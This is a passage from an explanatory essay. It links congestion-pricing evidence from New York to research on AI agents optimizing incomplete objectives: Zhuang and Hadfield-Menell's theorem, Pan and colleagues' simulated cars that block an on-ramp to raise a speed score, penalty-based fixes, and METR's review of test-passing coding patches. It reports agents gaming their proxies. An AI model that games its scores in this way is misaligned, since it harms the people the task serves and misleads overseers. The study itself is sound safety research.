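Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The agencies behind the toll paid for the extra monitors, according to the New York City Health Department's *Health Department to Use New York City Community Air Survey*, and the department's report ends by praising the toll's overall benefits. South Bronx Unite, which coauthored the study, opposed the toll before it began and is asking for more compensation. These interests don't show that the measurements are wrong. The department shares its data on request, so outside researchers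 could test whether the result depends on the choice of control site.

### How much pollution the toll could have moved

Traffic's share of pollution gives another way to judge the three results. The New York City Health Department estimates that vehicles produce about 14% of the city's PM2.5 emissions. If that share held everywhere, a 10% change in traffic would change PM2.5 levels by only 1.4%.

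This makes the Cornell result hard to accept as an effect of the toll. The study found that average daily maximum PM2.5 inside the zone was 22% lower than projected without the toll. Bloomberg's *New York City Congestion Fee Cuts Pollution by 22% in Toll Area* (2025) reports that traffic fell by about 11%. If traffic's share of particles in the zone matched its citywide share, even removing every vehicle would not reduce them by 22%. Traffic probably accounts for more of the pollution in Midtown and at the worst hour of the day, but the gap is large. The projection was probably too high, and some of the decline, inside the zone and across the region, probably had other causes. Cook and colleagues used a similar method and found no detectable effect on particles, though they had few sensors in the zone and their estimate was imprecise.

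The South Bronx figure is more plausible in size. If traffic accounts for the same share of particles there as it does citywide, local traffic would have to grow by about a seventh to raise particle levels by 2%. The increase needed would be smaller near a highway or if the extra vehicles were diesel trucks. Growth of a seventh on already congested roads would probably have shown up in the speed data.

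By the same arithmetic, a 5% increase in trucks on the Cross Bronx Expressway might change the air too little for any of these instruments to detect. The Health Department's finding is therefore good evidence that the toll did not make the air beside these highways much worse, but weaker evidence that no traffic shifted onto them.

### Parking, ambulances and shops

Drivers can also avoid the toll by parking just north of 60th Street and taking the subway, which would make it harder for other people to find parking there. The city's transportation department checked for this in what Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* calls the largest parking study in its history. It found little or no effect on parking availability inside or outside the zone.

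*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* examined about 1.6 million emergency calls for a sudden change at the 60th Street boundary once the toll began, and found that ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%. This comparison would overstate the benefit if the toll had slowed ambulances just north of the boundary, but the paper found little evidence of displacement to neighboring areas.

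The toll's estimated effect on shops and restaurants depends on the comparison used. The latest version of the Google Maps paper, which uses other cities as controls, finds little effect on spending or foot traffic in the zone. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* reports that visits to Manhattan appear to fall by 6.5% in a geographic comparison within New York, but that the decline is no longer significant when the researchers analyze what they call mobility communities. They concluded that the toll had rearranged activity in the zone without reducing it, and that the changes affected people differently depending on their income.

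### Milan and London

Other cities with similar charges have seen traffic outside the charging zone move in opposite directions. Cook and colleagues cite Gibson and Carnovale (2015), who found that traffic in Milan rose on roads that drivers could use instead of going downtown, and Herzog (2024), who found that London's charge reduced traffic on untolled roads leading into the center.

The results are consistent because drivers used London's approach roads to reach the zone, and used the Milan roads instead of driving through it. The charges also differed. As Prajapati notes, Milan's 2008 scheme charged vehicles by how much they polluted, so owners of cleaner cars had less reason to change their route.

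New York's tunnels and bridges into the zone resemble London's approach roads, and they had some of the largest gains in speed. The FDR Drive, which runs along the edge of the zone without a toll, is the closest counterpart to Milan's substitute roads. The Health Department found no significant rise in pollution beside it, but its monitors could have missed a modest increase in traffic.

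## A theorem about objectives that leave things out

An incomplete score can lead to good or bad results. New York's toll saved time for many drivers it never charged, but in the two-road model, an agency that ignored the second road made people worse off. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions that guarantee a bad result. They studied a simplified AI agent whose objective leaves out something people care about, and proved that in some settings, pursuing any such objective far enough does unlimited harm.

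### Incomplete contracts

The model builds on the economics of contracts between a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. These contracts rarely cover everything, because nobody can foresee every situation, describe it clearly and prove afterward what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI reward formulas are incomplete for much the same reasons.

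Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a weaker reward can be better overall. For example, paying teachers by test scores encourages them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same difficulty with self-driving cars, which are easier to reward for arriving quickly than for accommodating other drivers.

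The analogy has a limit. A worker paid to carry boxes will walk around a vase in their path, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, has no reason to avoid the vase.

### The model

The principal cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. True utility measures how well a state of the world meets the principal's true objective. The agent instead maximizes a proxy objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the rest unmentioned attributes.

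All the attributes draw on a limited resource, which the Alignment Newsletter suggests thinking of as money. Raising an attribute uses some of the resource, and lowering one frees some. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent starts from the world as it is and changes it gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go, or forever if the proxy has no upper limit. The principal can't predict which path the agent will take.

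If the agent's changes settle into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. This is because if one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resource on a mentioned attribute, which would raise the proxy. The proxy would not yet be at its highest, so the agent would not have finished.

This result doesn't show that the principal is worse off, because the harm can range from slight to disastrous depending on how low the floor is.

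### A road maintenance budget

Suppose a city spends 8 units of money a year on road maintenance, 2 on freeways and 6 on side streets. It hands the budget to an agent whose score counts only spending on freeways. The city's true utility is

U = 100 − 2^(6 − x) − 2^(6 − y)

where x is spending on freeways and y is spending on side streets. Each extra unit spent on one kind of road halves the harm from its poor condition. Spending on side streets can even be negative, if the agent sells off street lights to pay for more work on freeways.

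| Spending on freeways | Spending on side streets | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 6 | 83 |
| 3 | 5 | 90 |
| 4 | 4 | 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 90 |
| 6 | 2 | 83 |
| 7 | 1 | 67.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 35.75 |
| 9 | −1 | −28.1 |
| 10 | −2 | −156.1 |

Every gain for the freeways comes from the side streets, but the city benefits at first because the freeways need the money more. True utility peaks at an even split and is back at its starting level once the agent has moved 4 units. After that, it falls faster and faster while the agent's score keeps rising.

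The outcome depends on the lower limit on side-street spending. If the law requires the city to spend at least 3 units on side streets, the agent stops there and the city is better off than at the start. If the agent can cut side-street spending to zero but can't sell anything, true utility ends at 35.75. If it can also sell the street lights, true utility ends even lower.

### When the loss has no limit

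Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes the last case. It covers every proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and always rises with the attributes it mentions. For any level of true utility, however low, the agent will push true utility down to that level or below it if even one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

The theorem requires that for any level of true utility, the set of affordable states at or above that level is compact. Loosely, this means that if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level. (Here "affordable" refers only to the resource and ignores the floors.)

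The proof can be illustrated with a utility level of 83 in the road example. A continuous function always has a maximum on a compact set, so among the affordable states with a utility of at least 83, one has the highest proxy score. That state has 6 units for freeways and 2 for side streets. If the floor allows, the agent can raise its score further by moving a little more money to freeways. No state with a utility of at least 83 has a score that high, so the new state must have a utility below 83. An agent that keeps approaching the highest possible score must eventually end up among such states. The same argument works for any other level.

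Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. Without compactness, there is a proxy and a path along which true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level, no matter how far the agent goes.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so they give three conditions that together ensure it:

- Each attribute has diminishing returns. The true utility gained by spending one more unit of the resource on it never rises as the attribute grows, and it eventually approaches zero. Gains on the proxy therefore become nearly worthless to the principal, while the losses that pay for them don't shrink.
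- The attributes are independent, so that the value and cost of raising one don't depend on the levels of the others.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed amount. This rules out cases where later cuts to an attribute free almost no resources and do almost no harm.

The road example meets all three conditions. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called independence "an incredibly strong assumption". Real roads violate it, since a freeway is worth less if the streets leading to it are impassable. But the conditions are only one way to ensure compactness, so the theorem can still apply without independence.

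Even the paper's example does not lead to unlimited loss. It describes a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. In simulations, optimizing any two of the attributes eventually left the principal worse off than at the start. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of the first two, the agent raises each to about 7.1 and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. It would not cut them further even if the floors were lower, because the square of a negative value also counts toward the limit of 100.

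### Does the theorem describe the right kind of failure?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. In one way it is too weak, because the road example satisfies it and yet, with a floor of 3, the agent leaves the city better off. The theorem shows only that the outcome would be terrible if some floor were low enough.

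In another way, compactness is too strong, because it excludes any true utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose the city ranks all budgets as before, but on a scale that never falls below zero, because there is a limit to how bad roads can be. The agent would still run down the side streets, and the city would still regret it. But every affordable state now has a utility of at least zero, however deep the cuts, so the set of affordable states at or above zero is not compact and the theorem doesn't apply.

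Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest achievable true utility has some unmentioned attribute above its floor. An agent that drives every unmentioned attribute to its floor then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the start. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor at the start and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. The same agent then does more harm than if it had done nothing.

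With a floor of 3, the road example satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance, since the final utility of 90 is above the initial 83 but below the peak of 92. With a floor of 1, it satisfies both.

None of this undermines the proofs, and Neth relies on the result that unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum values. The critique narrows the scope of the main theorem, which is about unlimited loss, but it also shows that ordinary loss can occur in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

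Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because once an attribute is certain to reach its floor, it takes only one more step to conclude that the principal will be worse off. But people can investigate the condition for a particular attribute by asking whether a world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. They can do this without a complete utility function, though they have to know that the attribute exists.

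Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. They don't establish how soon the harm begins, and in the road example the city benefits until the agent has moved half of the budget.

### Objectives that mention everything

A proxy that includes every attribute can still cause the problem if it weighs them wrongly, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In some achievable states, no attribute can rise without another falling. A proxy can value every attribute and still have its maximum at whichever of these states the principal likes least. In the road example with a floor of zero, that state has all 8 units spent on freeways.

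But to reach it, the proxy must give side streets only 1/256 of their proper weight relative to freeways. If it gave them a sixteenth, the agent would stop at 6 units for freeways and 2 for side streets, where the city is no worse off than at the start. If it gave them a tenth, the city would gain. Including an attribute in the proxy can therefore help a great deal even if its weight is far too low. Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

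An agent may also give unmeasured attributes some weight because training has partly succeeded. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among tasks and acts partly on its score and partly on the true objective. The agent puts too little effort into what the score leaves out, but it still puts some effort into every task if the first bit of effort on each is valuable enough.

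Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as agents gain more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that someone should check. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools (ten tools form 45 pairs), so an evaluation that grows only in proportion to the tools covers a shrinking share of what should be checked. They conclude that agents' behavior becomes more distorted. However, the theorem they cite shows only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion, not that less coverage causes more. The loss also depends on how important the unchecked interactions are.

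### Holding everything else fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the agent improves the mentioned attributes while keeping all others unchanged. The proxy is then true utility with the unmentioned attributes held at their current levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

This remedy also prevents helpful trades. In the road example, an agent that has to keep side-street spending at 6 can do nothing, because the city has already spent the other 2 units on freeways. If the budget rose to 9, the agent could put the extra unit into freeways and raise true utility from 83 to 91. In general, the agent can produce gains only by using spare resources or making better trade-offs among the mentioned attributes.

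The principal has to know how to weigh the attributes in the proxy against each other, given the current state of everything else. The agent has to preserve attributes nobody has listed. Impact penalties are meant to approximate this by discouraging changes to the world in general. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that holding attributes fixed is often undesirable in a changing world. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the agent would have to keep cutting it to hold its height constant.

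### Updating the proxy

In the other remedy, the principal checks on the agent at regular intervals and either gives it a new proxy or switches it off. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources. Otherwise the agent could badly damage an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

If the agent is efficient, the principal should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where one more unit of the resource would add the most true utility. Near the current state, any gain on this proxy is also a gain in true utility. At the start of the road example, a little extra money does 16 times as much good on freeways as on side streets, so freeways are the right proxy. After the agent has moved 2 units, freeways and side streets are equally sensitive, and the principal should stop.

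The principal has to check often enough to keep up with the agent's speed. If the principal looks only after the agent has moved 4 units, the whole gain has already been made and lost. The agent must also let the principal change its proxy or switch it off.

Neth and one of the NeurIPS reviewers object that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing true utility, and that a principal who knew it would not need a proxy. This seems slightly too harsh, because the principal needs to know only which attributes matter most right now, not how to value every possible state. A city can discover that its side streets have become the more urgent problem without a formula for the value of its roads. But the principal must compare all the attributes, including unmeasured ones, which are the hardest to compare.

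Minnesota's transportation department did something similar when it limited ramp waits, but only after more than 30 years of metering.

The paper also combines the two remedies. At each check, the principal gives the agent a proxy that contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent shifts resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive while holding everything else fixed. If the city also spent 4 units on bridges, valued in the same way as the roads, the agent would leave the bridges alone and even out the other two. Repeating this leads to the best achievable state, provided that returns don't increase and costs don't fall as attributes grow. But the combined method has the requirements of both remedies.

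Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping whenever true utility starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. The principal only has to know whether things are getting better or worse. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, and it can fail if the harm appears late.

Limiting the agent's abilities could have a similar effect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study settings where random behavior is harmless but expert pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous. They prove that in these settings, a very capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the road example, the right limit would let the agent move exactly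 2 units, but the city would have to know where the peak is to set that limit.

### What the model leaves out

The proof assumes that the agent can lower any one attribute and use the resources this frees to raise another. But some attributes improve together, as delay on the two end-to-end roads did under a toll. According to an economics textbook from Saylor Academy, giving employees a stronger incentive for one task likewise raises their effort on tasks that complement it, though it lowers their effort on substitutes. An unmeasured variable is therefore not always at risk. Even when one improves, however, another may get worse, as when minimizing road 1's delay outright eliminated every trip.

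In the model, more of a mentioned attribute also always raises the proxy, so the agent always has a reason to take more from the unmentioned ones. In the side-by-side network, by contrast, the agency's proxy stops improving once the toll has emptied road 1. The delay there can't fall any further, so a higher toll does no more harm. A designer could limit the damage in the same way by giving an agent a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximize.

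Finally, only the agent changes the world in this model. The model therefore covers the direct channel of displacement but not the response channel. It leaves out drivers who switch roads or stay home because of a toll, and towns like Leonia that close their streets. Such responses can make the outcome better or worse than the theorem predicts, and Neth warns against counting on them to help.

They also make it harder to tell when a proxy has started to fail, because true utility can change for reasons unrelated to the agent, as traffic in London did during the pandemic.

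## Simulated cars that learned to block the on-ramp

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns an idealized agent that can keep improving its score forever. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained actual agents on deliberately flawed rewards and compared how weaker and stronger agents behaved. In one task, self-driving cars enter a busy highway. The goal is to keep commutes short, but the reward goes up with a seemingly harmless substitute, the average speed of traffic.

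### The merge experiment

The task runs in Flow, a traffic simulator in which an agent controls some of the cars. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. They go as fast as they can and tend to slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. Cars on an entrance ramp have to merge into this traffic. The agent observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. The agent can only set the acceleration of its own cars.

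The agent's policy is a neural network, a formula with many numbers (parameters) that training adjusts. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the speed proxy, then scored them on the true objective, which combines commute time with smooth driving. The smaller networks let the ramp cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. The larger ones stopped the controlled cars on the ramp. Highway cars no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

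An example with invented numbers shows how both averages can go up. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, and every trip is 5 miles long.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 50 mph | 60 mph |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 40 mph | 0 mph |
| Average speed | 49 mph | 54 mph |
| Highway trip | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ramp trip, if the block lasts an hour | 7.5 minutes | over 60 minutes |
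| Average trip | 6.15 minutes | over 10.5 minutes |

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which still uses a merging task of this kind, describes the key property of such a reward: a given increase in speed counts the same for every vehicle. Blocking the ramp therefore increases the reward whenever the highway cars gain more speed in total than the ramp cars lose. Here the highway cars gain 18 × 10 = 180 and the ramp cars lose 2 × 40 = 80. With only 8 highway cars, the gain would equal the loss.

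A stopped car also lowers the average speed by the same amount whether it waits one minute or an hour, while its commute keeps getting longer. In the example, blocking makes the average trip longer once the ramp trips exceed 16.5 minutes.

This is displacement through the direct channel, as with real ramp meters. But unlike the freeway figures that Minnesota's engineers relied on, the simulated agent's score covers every car, including those on the ramp. It still misses their delay because it measures speed instead of time, so putting a sensor on every road would not fix the problem.

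### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three kinds. With misweighting, the reward includes everything that matters but with the wrong relative weights, such as too small a penalty on hard acceleration when the aim is to limit carbon emissions. With an ontological error, the reward uses the wrong quantity for a concept, such as speed instead of commute time. With an error of scope, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

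To illustrate a scope error, Pan and colleagues describe a hypothetical city that finds it too costly to monitor speeds on all its roads, so it monitors only the highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. This is the two-road toll problem with a counter on only one road. In their simulation, they instead tested a reward that measured speed only near the merge.

In all, they tested nine faulty rewards on four tasks: driving, setting social distancing rules in a simulated pandemic, playing the video game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

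| Task | Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | True reward falls | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weights | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
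| Pandemic | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Weights | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Video game | Concept | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Concept | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. These five included only one of the four weighting errors, but three of the four errors of concept and the single error of scope. The result for weighting errors fits the road-budget example, where the city still gained from a score that gave side streets a tenth of their proper weight. But the researchers invented all nine errors, so we can't use these proportions to estimate how often real designers' mistakes cause harm.

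The pandemic task shows a similar trade-off. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The public would have had to accept strict rules before seeing any clear sign of an outbreak, and the proxy did not account for how politically difficult that would be.

In the video game, by contrast, an omitted variable improved along with the proxy. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer. Survival and points are complements, like the two roads joined end to end, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points.

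### Sudden shifts

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size instead of declining steadily as networks grew. The drop came when the agent switched to a different way of behaving, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Someone who tested several small networks on the merge task would have seen acceptable driving each time and had little reason to expect a somewhat larger network to block the ramp.

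The road-budget example had no such jump, because the agent moved money a little at a time. Merging may be different because a ramp car that enters slowly probably disrupts the highway more than one that enters at full speed. An agent may therefore have to stop completely before its score improves. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Network size is only one measure of an agent's ability, so the researchers tried others. In one traffic test, they kept the network the same size but rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the video game whose proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although a larger network had done no harm. The count of five harmful proxies therefore depends partly on how the agent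 is made stronger.

### How far to trust the result

The speed proxy in the on-ramp case is unusually bad. When Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs of a trained agent, the two usually rose and fell together, even where optimizing the proxy did harm. The speed proxy on the merge task was the only exception, with a negative correlation. It is a clear example of a bad score, but it is less useful for understanding proxies that seem to work well.

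The evidence is also thin in places. The researchers' published benchmark contains 23 trained networks for this proxy. One of the researchers labeled 7 of them as problematic by comparing their true rewards with those of the others. Each reward is an average over five runs of 270 steps. The network they chose as a trustworthy example had a single layer of four units, so the "larger" networks are larger only in comparison with a very small one.

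The researchers also chose which reward to treat as the true one. In the diabetes task, Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator with the roles reversed. For traffic, few people would dispute that drivers care more about arriving than about the average speed of all cars.

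Finally, the simulated drivers only follow the car ahead. They don't pick another ramp, leave at another time or call the police about a car that won't move. The experiment shows that an optimizer can find this kind of displacement without being told to look for it, but not how long the blockage would last among real drivers.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those a trusted policy would have taken at the same moments. For the speed proxy on the merge task, two of the three detectors could tell a bad policy from a good one 53% and 55% of the time, and the third 71%, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. No detector worked well on every task.

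### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use a trusted policy during training instead of afterward. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it works for the behavior they have in mind. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The relationship fails only when an agent does things human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

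Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition. A proxy is correlated if the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the merge task, the reference policy was a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, and under it they found a positive correlation between speed and the true reward. This doesn't contradict the negative correlation that Pan and colleagues found, which was measured on the behavior of agents trained on the proxy.

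The remedy is to train the agent to maximize

J − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

The terms are as follows:

- J is the average proxy reward the new policy earns.
- χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy and the reference policy spend their time. For each combination of situation and action, one divides the new policy's share of time by the reference policy's share. The average of these ratios over the new policy's time, minus 1, is χ².
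- σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, which puts the penalty in the same units as the reward.
- √(1 − r²) makes the penalty smaller for a better proxy. At r = 1 there is no penalty, because the proxy and the true reward then always agree.

Suppose a car under the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp, and ignore everything else about its driving. √χ² is only 0.1 if the new policy spends 2% of its time stopped there, but 8.9 if it spends 90%. If the reference policy never stops on the ramp, the penalty is infinite for any new policy that does.

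Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this objective leads to a guarantee. If G is the improvement in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, then the improvement in true reward is at least

(G − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

also in standard deviations. An agent that makes this expression positive must have improved the true reward, even though nobody measured it. The proof requires that the new policy never enter a combination of situation and action that the reference policy doesn't.

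In a realistic task there are too many combinations to list, so a second network estimates the ratios. It is trained to classify whether a given moment comes from the new policy or the reference policy, and the penalty grows with its confidence. The table shows the median true reward on the merge task over five training runs, in thousands (higher is better).

| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
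| Reference policy (imitates human drivers) | −2.28 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual situations | −2.18 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual combinations of both | −1.15 |
| True reward (impossible in practice) | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent blocked the ramp and did about 25 times worse than the reference policy. When trained on the same score with the penalty on combinations, it achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. So the agent found a better way to merge instead of just copying human drivers.

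The penalty on unusual actions resembles one developers already use to train chatbots on human preferences. It compares the two policies' choices at each moment but ignores where those choices lead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in actions can add up to a very different situation. For example, a patient who gets slightly too little insulin each time may end up with dangerous glucose levels. In the traffic simulation, however, the action penalty did nearly as well as the best method.

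The results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. At half the best weight, the median result was still good, but results varied so much that at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best weight, the median fell to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Five times the best weight gave −1.85, still better than the reference policy, so setting the penalty too high is safer than setting it too low. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight using the true reward, which a designer who needs this method would not have.

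### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every reward the designer might have meant. These are all the reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They fix the mean and variance of these functions so that one can't give a policy a worse score merely because its scale is larger. They then use a max-min objective, which means that they find the reward function that gives each policy its lowest score and train the agent to do as well as possible on that function.

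The worst reward turns out to have an exact formula where the reference policy provides data. With G and χ² as before, the agent maximizes

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

The first term is the proxy gain, discounted because the proxy is only partly reliable. The second is the most harm that the rest of the agent's departure from the reference policy could do. The whole departure can be drawn as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, with length √χ². One of the shorter sides, G, is the part that raises the proxy. By Pythagoras's theorem, the other has length √(χ² − G²), and the worst reward penalizes it as heavily as the correlation allows. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses the whole length √χ², so it also penalizes the part that raises the proxy.

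Suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and √χ² is 1.25, so the other side of the triangle is 0.75. If r is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.35 standard deviations, while the earlier formula gives a minimum of only 0.31. If r is 0.3, the value Liu and colleagues used for traffic, the true reward could fall by 0.42 standard deviations.

They compared the methods on the merge task, using a different scale for the true reward from Laidlaw and colleagues.

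| Policy | True reward | Worst-case reward | Time in combinations the reference policy never visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −19,600 | 0.038% |
| Same method, with a better-trained second network | −799 | −13,500 | 0.018% |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | 0 |
| Max-min with known features | −675 | −11,900 | 0 |

All the methods beat the reference policy on the true reward, and the older method did best. Max-min gained less but had a much better worst case. That seems a reasonable trade for a designer who has little idea what the proxy leaves out.

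The max-min policy's worst case is still poor, however, at −268 standard deviations on a scale where the reference policy always scores 0. The policy could therefore do far worse than ordinary driving, and the mathematics doesn't prove that it improves traffic. The evidence that it does is its score on the one true reward the researchers tested.

Max-min is also sensitive to r. Of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy that beat the reference policy on the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case result, which they could calculate without the true reward, and the choice worked in this task. The best penalty weight in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment corresponds to an r of about 0.98 under their formula. Both groups chose these values by searching for good results, so neither value measures how reliable the speed proxy is. Liu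 and colleagues suggest estimating r by asking someone to supply the true reward for a sample of situations.

The version with known features assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features with unknown weights. For the merge task, the features were speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead. The policy's worst result across all such rewards was 0.20, slightly better than the reference policy. When the researchers replaced speed with commute time, which was not on the list, the worst result fell to −0.12. Plain max-min scored −0.06 in both tests. Listing features protects against wrong weights, but much less against costs missing from the list.

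### Where the guarantee stops

Both guarantees cover only combinations of situation and action that occur under the reference policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward describes only those combinations, so, as Liu and colleagues note, the true reward for any other combination can be arbitrarily bad. Their worst-case figures exclude every simulated run that included an unvisited combination, so the figures understate the risk for the two policies that sometimes reached one.

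The methods deal with this by keeping the agent away from unfamiliar behavior. Human drivers rarely block the ramp, so the methods stop the agent from blocking it even if no one knows that blocking is harmful. They would also stop the agent from using a good merging technique that no human driver has tried. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that if improving requires something the reference policy never does, their method can't find the improvement. They also prove that in some cases the guaranteed improvement can't rise above zero, even when a better policy exists that sticks to familiar behavior.

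Keeping the agent away from unfamiliar combinations also depends on how well the second network detects them. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the original method still entered unvisited combinations because the second network had been trained too little. They found no such cases for the max-min policy in traffic. But they also found none for any policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, and they caution that the network may have failed to detect rare events.

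If the reference policy itself shifts costs, an agent that stays close to it will tend to shift them too. If Minnesota's old metering strategy had been the reference policy, 20-minute waits at some ramps would have counted as normal. The proofs also assume that the true reward depends only on the situation and action that the model records. If the model has no variable for noise beside the ramp, the penalty can fail to distinguish two policies even when one is much louder.

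Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tries this on the same merge task, using feedback on the agent's behavior. Feedback could cover situations the reference policy never reaches, but only if the people giving it can see who is waiting on the ramp.

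## Coding agents judged by tests

A coding agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that can also edit files and run commands. It receives a request such as a bug report and returns a patch, a set of changes to a program's code. Developers usually score the patch with automated tests, which run the code and check the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, a patch succeeds if it passes the tests for the requested change and doesn't break tests that passed before.

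Test results are a convenient score for training and comparing agents, but they don't directly measure how readable, secure or maintainable the code is, or how long someone spent checking it.

### What maintainers would accept

Developers propose a patch in a pull request (PR), and a project maintainer decides whether to merge it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 agent-written PRs without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

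METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR scaled the agents' results so that 68% counted as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the agents still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

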